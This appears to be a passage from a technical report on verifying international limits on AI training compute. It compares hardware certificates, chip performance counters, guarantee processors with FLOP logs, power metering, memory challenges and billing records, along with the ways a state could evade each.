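Baker and colleagues propose the "hardware-backed workload certificate" to establish the purpose of a computation. It is the main element of what they call the on-chip layer of verification, in which the prover's own AI chips supply the evidence. The chip would sign a statement of how it produced a result. One certificate might attest that a model was produced from certain code and training data, and another that a certain model generated a text in response to a given input. If the certificates identified models and data by their hashes, B would not have to see the files.

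A limited, open-source version already exists. Ensuring that every workload has a certificate is much harder, because A could certify its permitted runs and leave out a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues would rely on permanent secure boot to prevent this. The chip would run only approved system software, which would record every workload with or without A's consent. The chipmaker currently usually decides which software to approve, but Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer this power to a verifier.

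The scheme requires a secure boot system that A cannot secretly disable and a signing key that A cannot secretly read or replace. Confidential computing is not essential, but it would help by letting B test A's model without B seeing the model or A seeing the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

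Identifying a model's weights and training data on the chip, even if A has deliberately disguised them, remains an open research problem. The system software can read the chip's programs and memory, but it has to work out which numbers are weights and which are training data. A could, for example, store the weights in scrambled form and label the job a weather simulation.

A FLOP counter would make such tricks easier to notice. At 40% utilisation, A's hall does about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the certificates for that period added up to only 5.7 × 10²⁵, B could ask A to account for the other 5 × 10²⁴. Together with the certificates, this comparison would address every verification goal that Baker and colleagues set out except finding hidden clusters.

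Baker and colleagues think the on-chip layer offers the clearest view of a chip's work, because every other method has to infer that work from outside. Their main reservation is that the same chip does the work and checks it, so better security can mean a slower chip or a later release, both of which chipmakers have commercial reasons to avoid. Manufacturers also usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made, so fixing one could mean replacing millions of chips. Baker and colleagues expect that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips probably won't be robust enough, though they allow that existing features might be adequate.

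### What current chips support

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It released an early version in July 2023 and made the feature generally available in February 2024. The chip has to work with an Intel or AMD processor that has its own trusted execution environment, and the verifier checks signed reports from both the chip and the processor.

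The main change since then is in how many chips can share one protected environment:

| Nvidia platform | Chips in one protected environment | Links between the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), standard mode | 1 | none |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | up to 8 | encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, as announced | encrypted |

Hopper's eight-chip mode is now generally available, and its attestation covers both the chips and the switches that connect them, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 for both single-chip and multi-chip use, and its *Release Notes* add the B300. Older papers can give the impression that only single chips are supported. Gu and colleagues, for instance, tested one H100 at a time because their server did not support more.

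*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports an independent test of a server with eight B300 chips, which its operator can divide into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. Groups of two worked, and two such groups could run side by side, with only its own chips visible to each. Groups of four started up correctly, but the researchers did not run calculations on them, and a software fault prevented a full test of all eight chips together.

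They also found that a customer cannot attest the host software that sets up the switches and decides which chips can exchange data, or the routing tables that software writes. Under a treaty, B therefore could not rely on the signed reports to learn how A had connected its chips. B would need that information to verify a limit on cluster size.

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would extend the protected environment to a whole rack. VentureBeat reported from the product's January 2026 announcement that Vera Rubin encrypts every connection among 72 AI chips and 36 conventional processors, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Rubin platform as supported. Both sources describe the product's features rather than test results. In June, Nertney and Gilson still called it a challenge to attest dozens of components as a single system.

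Even a rack holds only a small fraction of the chips used in a large training run. A's 20,000 chips would form 2,500 groups of eight, or 278 racks of 72. B could attest each group separately but would still need other evidence that all the groups had worked on the same model.

How much confidential mode slows a chip depends on the workload. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. Several language models answering users' requests produced 13% to 27% less output, because confidential mode slows traffic between the chip and the conventional processor. For one model, changing a single scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss. NVIDIA reports smaller losses, of 1% to 7.5%, for a different model with newer software. Both tests measured models in use, so they don't establish how much the mode would slow a long training run.

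Some of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market also support single-chip confidential mode. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes specify the firmware that the H20 and H800 need for it.

The evidence is thinner for Chinese-designed accelerators. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, along with Google and the British company Graphcore, among the designers that have implemented or announced some version of confidential computing. They cite only one 2024 research paper for Huawei, and it does not establish that the chips Huawei sells today can sign reports for a foreign verifier. If an agreement covered those chips, Huawei would have to give other states its own root certificate, reference values and revocation service, and B would have to decide whether to trust them.

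## Counting operations inside the chip or at its connections

The count of work that a chip signs could come from the performance counters already in today's chips, from thousands of small circuits built into future chips, or from a separate processor that monitors the data entering and leaving the chip. Only the performance counters are in use so far, and companies use them only to run their chips efficiently. The separate processor is the most ambitious idea because it could also trace which chips' work went into a particular model.

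### Reading the chip's own performance counters

An AI chip does almost all of its arithmetic in its tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. An H100 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and the tensor cores in each can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle. At the maximum clock speed of 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip can do 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10⁹, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the peak speed that Nvidia advertises. Anyone who knows how often the tensor cores were busy and how fast the clock was running can estimate how much of this capacity the chip used.

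Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, built a measure of utilisation at Nvidia from these two readings:

U ≈ (share of cycles with tensor cores active) × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Suppose the tensor cores of one of State A's H100s are active in half of all cycles, and the clock averages 80% of its maximum. Utilisation is then 40%, and the chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a week.

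To test the measure, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format, so they knew how much arithmetic each one required. The raw estimates were typically one or two percentage points too high, because chips process matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill any gaps with zeros, which adds some arithmetic. After they corrected for this padding, at least 95% of the estimates for every combination were within two points. For a chip at 40% utilisation, two points is 5% of the count. The correction depends on details of the workload that A might not want to share, but an agreement that counted every operation the chip performed, including padding, wouldn't need the correction.

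Real training jobs gave a rougher match. Across 608 jobs on between 8 and 5,888 H100s, the counters and the training software's own figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, at a typical utilisation of about 25%. Software errors caused some of the difference. In one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation and the counters 26%, because the software used the wrong dimensions for part of the model and overstated its FLOP about threefold. In another, on 256 newer chips, the software reported 26% and the counters 34%, mostly because the software left out activation recomputation. Adding it brought the software's figure to 33%. Developers with no reason to cheat can therefore miscount badly, and counters would give State B an independent figure to compare with theirs.

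Tensor-core activity doesn't show which number format a chip is using, which matters more to a treaty than to a company watching its efficiency. A reading of 40% could mean 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a week with 16-bit numbers or 4.8 × 10²⁰ with 8-bit numbers, so B would have to assume the faster format or get separate counts for each. Pedersen and colleagues read format-specific counters in their tests, using an Nvidia profiling tool called Nsight Compute. But that tool adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to a program's running time, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), so no developer could leave it on during a training run. A treaty meter would need a way to read those counters with much less slowdown.

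The measure also ignores the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units. This makes little difference to the count if the operator isn't hiding anything, since matrix multiplications account for 99.8% of the operations in a standard transformer layer. Hiding computation on these units would be slow. On an H100 they can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so A's 20,000 chips would need almost two and a half years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on them.

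A greater danger is that A could falsify the readings on their way to B, since software under the owner's control normally collects them. Ansari rates existing counters as the weakest of the three designs against an adversary, because chipmakers intended them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, adds that a resourceful owner can modify a chip or put a layer of software in front of it.

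Signed firmware could read the counters instead and put the total in the chip's attestation report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, and that one of these has access to the whole chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that some mechanisms of this kind may need only new firmware or drivers.

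The firmware would also need protection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), which proposes chips that need a licence to run, gives high importance to verifying firmware and blocking a return to earlier versions. If earlier versions weren't blocked, A could reinstall last year's firmware, which has a valid Nvidia signature but no meter. The paper also suggests redundant meters, so that an attacker would have to falsify several readings consistently.

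Even a perfectly secure counter would give only one total per chip, with nothing to link it to a particular model.

### Allowances that run down as the chip works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that counts down. The designer would scatter thousands of "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a small but necessary part of it, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Every block stores a number called a usage allowance and follows four rules:

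- The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
- A valid licence raises it by a set amount.
- Each operation that the block permits lowers it by one.
- At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

Under this arrangement, B would learn only the maximum amount of work A's chips could have done, which is the total the licences allowed. If the licences covered 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, B would know that the chips had stayed under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual amount could be much lower, partly because a restart wipes out any unused allowance. Petrie suggests that the blocks could one day produce a signed log of the computations they had permitted, which would turn them into meters, but leaves this to future work.

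The paper also does not address how to convert the events each block counts in its own part of the chip into FLOP. If 10,000 blocks each controlled an equal share of the arithmetic, a chip doing 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a week would use up 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of each block's allowance. But real workloads would use some parts of the chip more than others, and the whole calculation goes wrong if one part stops, so the busiest block would set the limit. A block that controlled a data switch would count packets, and the number of packets per FLOP varies from program to program. An allowance large enough for every legitimate workload would let some workloads do considerably more computation than intended.

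The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks a licence's signature makes up most of each block and needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The design is hard to defeat by physical tampering because an attacker would have to disable most of its many blocks, one by one, without damaging the circuits beside them. Rewriting the workload might be easier. If some route through the chip had no block on it, A could use only that route without lowering any allowance. Petrie calls this an execution bypass and would prevent it by auditing the chip's layout to make sure every route passes through several blocks. For a treaty, the chipmaker would have to show both sides the complete design of a leading chip, which is one of its most valuable secrets.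 It would also have to build the blocks in from the start, so chips already in data centres would remain unmetered.

### A guarantee processor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne's design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), moves the checking out of the AI chip's circuits and into a small *guarantee processor*, which monitors the chip and signs statements about its work. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The guarantee processor could be open-source, because it is much simpler than an AI chip and contains none of the chipmaker's trade secrets. Engineers from A and B could study its design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen devices.

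The version with the strongest checks routes all data and instructions for the accelerator through a component called an *interlock*, where the guarantee processor can read them and, if necessary, block them. The guarantee processor then doesn't need to see inside the accelerator, because results can reach other chips only through the interlock.

The best place for the interlock depends partly on how much data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne give approximate data rates for an H100 and estimate how much computing power it would take to encrypt and authenticate the traffic at each point:

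| Position of the interlock | Data rate | Cost of encryption, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| On the direct links to neighbouring chips | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| On the connection to the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

They consider the last position, the network interface controller, the most promising for outside developers. Each server already has this card, which handles its traffic with the rest of the cluster, and companies can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. Amazon does this with its own cards in racks of Nvidia chips.

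A guarantee processor on the network card would miss most of the data exchanged between chips in the same server or rack, because that data travels over direct links that bypass the card. The processor would have to treat the whole server or rack as a single unit. If A arranged its 20,000 chips in 278 racks of 72, B might get a reliable record of the traffic between racks but still have to rely on the chips' own counters inside each rack.

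An interlock monitors data, not arithmetic, wherever it is placed. Petrie and Aarne assume that it can keep a running count of the local chip's FLOP, and suggest that the count could come from performance counters, the programs sent to the chip, or an estimate based on power use. The first two methods require some of the trust in the chip that the interlock was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the same project, considers what the guarantee processor could do if the chip's own data could not be trusted. It could still rely on its own clock and the traffic that passed through it, and assume that the chip ran at peak speed whenever it was on. B would never miss an operation, but for a chip at 40% utilisation the count would be 2.5 times the true number.

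Spot checks could narrow the gap. The developer would declare each operation, such as the multiplication of two particular matrices, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random part of the result. Petrie and Aarne suggest making this processor powerful enough to check the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip. Such checks would confirm that the declared operations took place but wouldn't rule out undeclared ones, so B would also want to compare the declared total with what the chip could have done in the time.

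### Following compute from chip to chip

The interlock's main advantage is that it can connect a count to a model. A developer with its own data centre could claim that 80% of its compute serves customers and 20% goes to training, when the whole site is working on one large run. It could also describe the stages of a single run as several unrelated runs. The chips' totals would be correct in both cases, so they would not expose the false description.

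The 2024 report proposed that each guarantee processor attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a verifier could trace these receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add them up. But chips in a training run send results back and forth, so simple addition would count the same work many times, a problem the 2024 report listed as an open question.

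Petrie and Aarne answer it with a log that has a separate entry for each source of computation. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID for the accelerator and sets its FLOP count to zero. The count then rises as the accelerator works.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
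4. The receiving interlock reads that log. It adds any sources it did not already have, and for sources it did have, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

If Lₓ(s) is the count that chip x's log gives for source s, then after a message from chip y the new entry is

Lₓ(s) = max(Lₓ(s), Lᵧ(s))

and the compute that could have influenced chip x's data is the sum of all its entries. Taking the maximum works because each source's count only ever goes up. A count of 4 from a given source already includes the 3 that the same source reported earlier.

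In this example, two chips, X and Y, train a model in two stages. Counts are in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, and X1 is the ID of X's first session.

| Event | X's log | Y's log |
|---|---|---|
| X does 3 units of work and Y does 2 | X1: 3 | Y1: 2 |
| X sends its results to Y | X1: 3 | X1: 3, Y1: 2 |
| X does 1 more and Y does 2 more | X1: 4 | X1: 3, Y1: 4 |
| Y sends its results to X, which saves a checkpoint | X1: 4, Y1: 4 | X1: 3, Y1: 4 |
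| Both chips restart and load the checkpoint | X1: 4, Y1: 4, X2: 0 | X1: 4, Y1: 4, Y2: 0 |
| X does 2 and Y does 3 | X1: 4, Y1: 4, X2: 2 | X1: 4, Y1: 4, Y2: 3 |
| Y sends its results to X | X1: 4, Y1: 4, X2: 2, Y2: 3 | X1: 4, Y1: 4, Y2: 3 |

The log gives totals of 8 units for the first stage and 13 for the finished model, which match the work the chips did. If the chips kept a single running total instead of a log, Y would send X a figure of 7 at the end of the first stage. X would add its own 4 and get 11, counting its first 3 units twice. The error would be worse in the second stage. Both chips would start from the checkpoint's figure of 11 and reach 13 and 14, and X would add these to get 27, more than twice the true total.

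The record of the first stage's work survives the restart because the system exports the checkpoint with a signed certificate containing the full log. When the chips reload the checkpoint, their interlocks can copy the old entries into the new logs. If the cap were 10 units, each stage alone would comply, but the log would show that the model's total exceeded the cap. The 2024 report adds that a guarantee processor could block a chip from combining results whose total computation exceeded the limit.

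B would not have to see these details. The guarantee processors could reduce the log to a signed statement that a model with a certain hash took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

The log is small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so A's 20,000 chips would need about 560 kilobytes, and a cluster of a million chips about 30 megabytes. Recording every operation would take far more space; Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of records every second.

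A chip may keep calculating while it sends a long message, so the log at the start of the message may not include all the work behind the end of it. The interlock can allow for this by adding a margin to the count in advance and stopping the message if the chip exceeds it. The interlocks also need to authenticate every message, or A could edit a log in transit, so they would exchange cryptographic keys before the work began. They could also report which chips had permission to communicate, which would give B the information about the cluster's layout that current Nvidia attestation leaves out.

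### What the log counts, and data from outside

The log covers everything that could have influenced a model, so it often includes work that didn't. If a chip is used to answer customers' questions in the morning and for a training run in the afternoon, without a restart in between, the morning's work counts towards the model. A single message from a large cluster adds that cluster's whole history to the receiver's log. Honest developers would have to keep their projects well separated to avoid inflated totals.

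This breadth also affects distillation, in which a student model learns from a parent model's outputs. If A trained the parent on metered chips, the compute count attached to those outputs would include all of the parent's training compute. Two states that adopted flexHEG would have to decide whether to count that compute toward the student's total or leave it out, as the EU does.

Discarded work mostly counts too, as it does under the EU's rules, because a chip's count includes the samples it generates and rejects. The exception, Petrie and Aarne note, is work towards messages the chip never sends, such as failed attempts at a chain of reasoning. A chip that produced only failed attempts and sent nothing would not appear in the model's log.

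The obvious way for A to evade the log is to discard a checkpoint's certificate and load the weights as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". To prevent it, the interlock would record the hash and size of all data from outside the system, and A would have to account for that data in one of two ways.

A could ask an auditor to inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and certify that humans produced it. Alternatively, A could show that the data was old, either by having an auditor confirm seeing the same hash three months earlier or by having published the hash on a blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries are very hard to change. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay before each restart, Petrie and Aarne calculate that A would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The delay only slows a breach, because A could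 pass 10²⁶ FLOP soon after the first three months. A strict cap would therefore need the audit.

Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, as long as the interlocks kept a running total. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form. If an agreement allowed, for example, one unexplained gigabyte a day, A would need more than two years to bring in the weights.

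### Accuracy, burden and dependence on the chipmaker

| | Performance counters | Security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | total for each chip | upper limit for each chip | total for each model |
| Accuracy | about 2 points of utilisation in controlled tests, if the number format is known | untested; no conversion to FLOP | no better than the local count it uses |
| Burden on developers | almost none | regular licences | encrypted traffic, separated projects, audits of outside data |
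| Help needed from the chipmaker | signed firmware | a redesigned chip | little for a network card, more for the local count |
| Built by late 2026 | in use for managing efficiency | no | partial prototype based on power measurements |

Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the scheme. If encryption were the only expense, an interlock on the network card would stay within the 1–2% limit, and one on the direct links between chips would stay within the 5% limit. Nobody has measured the real cost. Ansari describes the effect of passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor as an open engineering question and warns that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

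None of the three designs exists as a working treaty meter. Nvidia has used its counter-based measure across large groups of chips, including a month-long training run on 6,144 of them, where it agreed with the training software to within one percentage point on average. Those readings went to the company's own dashboards, and no adversary was trying to falsify them. In 2024 the flexHEG team set out to build a demonstration unit from standard parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the unit to meet all of the security requirements. By 2025 a prototype could monitor a chip's power use, but it did not test an interlock or the multi-chip log. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

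Ansari recommends adapted counters first, for domestic regulation where companies cooperate, and guarantee processors where the parties need more assurance. Two rival states would need more assurance, but they would still benefit from early work on the counters, because a guarantee processor needs a reliable count from each chip before it can add up the compute used for a model.

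## Estimating compute from power, memory and billing records

State B could also use evidence that doesn't depend on reports from A's chips. Electricity meters measure how much energy the chips used, memory tests can show that a chip had little memory free for a hidden job, and cloud companies' bills record who rented which chips and for how long. These methods would all work with chips already in data centres, but none counts operations directly, so B has to infer the number and allow for error.

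### From energy to operations

Every operation takes some energy, so the energy a chip uses limits how many operations it can have done. If the chips used E joules and can do at most e_max operations per joule, then

C ≤ E × e_max

An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, or 700 joules per second. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Suppose meters in A's hall show that its 20,000 chips drew an average of 500 watts each for 90 days. They used 7.8 × 10¹³ joules (about 22 gigawatt-hours) and could have done at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The meters lower B's limit from the 1.6 × 10²⁶ it would get by counting the chips and assuming peak speed. But if the chips' utilisation was 40%, they did only 6.2 × 10²⁵.

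The limit also depends on B knowing e_max. Baker and colleagues explain that when a chip's clock speeds up, its output rises in proportion but its power use rises faster, so running a chip more slowly can yield more computation per joule. If A gained 40% in efficiency by slowing its chips down, the limit would go back up to 1.6 × 10²⁶, and the meters would not have lowered it. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly double the limit again.

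To get an estimate instead of an upper limit, B would need the chips' actual efficiency at each moment:

C = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P is the power in watts and e is the number of operations per joule. Efficiency varies with the number format, how much data moves to and from memory, the cooling, the chip's age and, to a lesser extent, the values of the numbers being multiplied. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think the error could be small for a known workload, but B may not know the workload. The same power reading might correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions (inference).

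A could exploit this by choosing which chips to declare for which job. Suppose one server used enough energy for either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and another used enough for either 200 of training or 100 of inference. A declares 100 units of training on the first and 100 of inference on the second, but actually did 200 of inference on the first and 200 of training on the second. It can produce all the results it declared while hiding 100 units of each kind. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only declarations that assign work to hardware efficiently.

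A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but B must then subtract the power used by cooling, networking and conventional processors. Metering each chip is more precise but requires thousands of devices between the chips and their power supplies. Either way, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They could also check whether the cooling equipment was removing about as much heat as the power readings implied.

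Power readings are most useful for showing that a hall is off or nearly idle. They are much weaker evidence of what a busy hall is doing, because climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power, as Ansari points out. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Newer work includes *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026).

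### Subtracting the declared workloads

*Compute accounting* means checking that a data centre's declared workloads add up to all the work its chips could have done. Any remainder is the most work A could have hidden there. B would separately test whether the declarations are true, for example by rerunning parts of a workload.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the subtraction with outside sensors. They distinguish *model FLOP*, which count each operation once, from *hardware FLOP*, which also count repeated operations.

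| Basis of the account | What B measures | How much the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | hours each chip was active | declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × highest plausible utilisation) |
| Operations | hardware FLOP, estimated from power | declared model FLOP × lowest plausible ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP |
| Physical signature | hours each chip was active | hours when power or data traffic followed the pattern expected from the declared work |

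**Chip-hours** are the easiest to measure, since a meter on each server's power supply only has to distinguish active chips from inactive ones. It is harder to decide how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues estimate that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. B would assume a figure close to the best achieved on similar work, so that A couldn't claim extra hours by pretending to be inefficient.

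Counting operations avoids guessing utilisation, but the count includes recomputation, which an operator's declared figure may leave out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier makes no allowance for recomputation, an honest operator appears to be hiding 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the verifier accepts the extra 50% as normal, an operator that recomputed nothing can hide that amount. The agreement could cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP, though a strict cap would make training less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so this method suits halls that only serve customers.

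**Physical signatures** are patterns in power use or data traffic over time. B could run the declared workload on its own similar chips and compare the pattern with the one from A's hall. This would help if A found a more efficient way to train than B had assumed, because the new method might alter the pattern. But A might be able to compress a workload into fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern. Baker and colleagues list whether this is feasible as an open question.

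Some jobs in an AI data centre may have nothing to do with AI but still use chip-hours. A could move these jobs to ordinary processors or, if they aren't secret, let B inspect their code.

### What an unexplained tenth could hide

Suppose A's 20,000 chips are active for the whole of a 180-day period, which gives 86.4 million chip-hours. A declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference. B assumes a utilisation of 50% for the training and 20% for the inference. Each chip could do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour at peak speed, so the account is:

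- Training: 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 27.8 million chip-hours
- Inference: 3.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.2) = 50.0 million chip-hours
- Unexplained: 86.4 − 77.8 = 8.6 million chip-hours, or 10% of the total

The amount of computation this represents depends on how efficiently A could have used those hours and how many halls have a similar gap.

| Utilisation of the hidden work | One hall | Ten such halls |
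|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 60% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A could not have broken a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in the unexplained hours with one hall, even at peak speed, but could have done so with ten halls at 40% utilisation. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, a tenth of one hall could break the limit in about two weeks. The tolerance therefore has to be set in FLOP, and B has to carry the unexplained amount over from one period to the next in case a hidden run continues.

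The gap may also have an innocent explanation. If A's training run achieved 38% utilisation instead of 50%, it would have taken 36.5 million chip-hours, and no chip-hours would be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could help A reach the assumed efficiency, but that would give a rival useful technology.

This gets harder as the country's stock of chips grows. To keep hidden work across ten halls below 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the cap, B would have to account for more than 97% of the chip-hours, assuming hidden work could run at 60% utilisation. An error of a few percentage points in the assumed utilisation of honest work could use up that margin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and puts its development time at less than a year. These estimates seem more plausible for a few halls with simple workloads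 than for all of a large country's data centres.

### Filling the memory so that nothing else fits

A chip needs memory to train a model. If a verifier could make the chip's operator fill that memory with data the verifier could check, there would be little room for a hidden job. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, works out how this might be done without trusting the chip.

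In the simplest version, B sends enough random data to fill 99% of the memory and asks for it back at the end of the period. Random data can't be compressed, so A could not free the space and still return everything. This takes a lot of communication, however. Over the slow link that the note assumes, filling one chip would take about 17 minutes. A second version needs only short messages:

1. B sends a short random seed. The chip uses a deliberately slow formula to expand it into a string of bits, y, that fills the memory.
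2. At each check, B sends a new seed, which the chip quickly expands into another string, r, of the same length.
3. The chip returns a single bit, r · y mod 2. This shows whether the number of positions where both strings contain a 1 is odd or even.
4. B raises an alarm if the answer is wrong or late.

If A had deleted a large part of y, the chip would have to rebuild it with the slow formula and would miss the deadline. A has a 50% chance of guessing each answer correctly, but about a one in a million chance of guessing 20 in a row.

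A might instead keep y on a disk, or have the server's ordinary processor do the checks. The disk should be too slow, since an H100 reads its own memory about 300 times faster than it can load data from a disk. The author is less sure that timing would reveal the use of the ordinary processor, and suggests replacing step 3 with a matrix multiplication, which AI chips do much faster than ordinary processors. The author had not tried the scheme on an H100 and warns that the note probably contains major errors.

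This protocol can only show that a chip is running nothing besides the protocol itself. The note also sketches a version that would let the chip run one approved program, but the cryptography it relies on would slow the program enormously. The author doubts that either version is needed, since American and Chinese technicians could set up approved chips together in a data centre in Greenland.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested a related memory challenge on an H100. The chip had to keep a 60-gigabyte block of random data in its fast memory and answer questions about it at random moments within two-minute windows. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block out of the chip's memory and caused a visible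 delay. The test had little effect on power use or on the speed of models that fitted in memory alongside the block. The study did not measure rates of false alarms or missed violations, and under this design an unregistered chip of the same model could answer in place of a registered one.

Large clusters are a problem for any test of this kind because one model can be split across many chips. With 60 of its 80 gigabytes full, each H100 has 20 gigabytes free, so A's 20,000 chips would have 400 terabytes free in total. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up less than one terabyte. Even if B filled 99% of every chip's memory, 16 terabytes would remain. Training in such small fragments would be slow, but nobody has shown how slow, and the LessWrong note does not analyse clusters.

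Monfared and colleagues also tested puzzles that occupy a chip's arithmetic units. In one type, B sends a seed for two large random matrices, X and Y, and the chip must return their product, Z, before a deadline. B can check Z without repeating the multiplication by choosing a random vector v and comparing X(Yv) with Zv. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five such checks take roughly 2,000 times fewer operations than the full product. B would notice other work on the chip because it delays the answers. But the puzzles use a lot of electricity and reduce the useful work the chip can do, so an agreement could hardly require them all the time.

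B could instead require A to erase all of its machines' memory at regular intervals. In samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, the engineering firm Amodo describes filling a machine's memory with values calculated from a seed and then asking for some of them at random. Each value depends on a long chain of earlier ones, so the machine can't rebuild a missing value in time to answer. In the trial, the server had one millisecond to answer, in which its processor could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation. Rebuilding a missing value would take at least 65,536.

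Amodo estimates from speeds measured with H200 chips that wiping one tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Including the tray's disks could raise this to more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes. A weekly wipe would therefore take up less than 1% of A's computing time without the disks, but about a seventh with them.

Wiping the machines would limit a hidden run to the computation A could do between wipes. A's hall does 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a week at 40% utilisation, about a twentieth of a 10²⁶ cap. This works only if A wipes all the machines at the same time and can't copy the hidden model elsewhere first, so B would also need to monitor the network. When A reloaded its declared models, B would have to check that the files contained nothing else.

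### Billing records

Cloud companies' billing records show each customer's chip-hours, what hardware they rented and how it was connected. Ansari rates these records as ready to use now. Customers would find them hard to falsify because the cloud company keeps them and has commercial reasons to get them right.

Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. In the 20,000-chip example, a customer would need at least 28 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. If the customer split them equally among five companies, each would see only 5.6 million. To detect the total, the companies would have to pool their records and confirm who ultimately controlled each account.

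Bills give an upper limit on a customer's compute, but they don't show what the customer did with it. They also omit chips that a developer owns and runs itself, which may be most of the chips that matter to a treaty. In an agreement between states, the cloud company is also a less independent source, because a state could order a company on its territory to alter its books. The other state would need to compare the bills with power readings or other evidence that the first state doesn't control.

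### Recognising training from its traces

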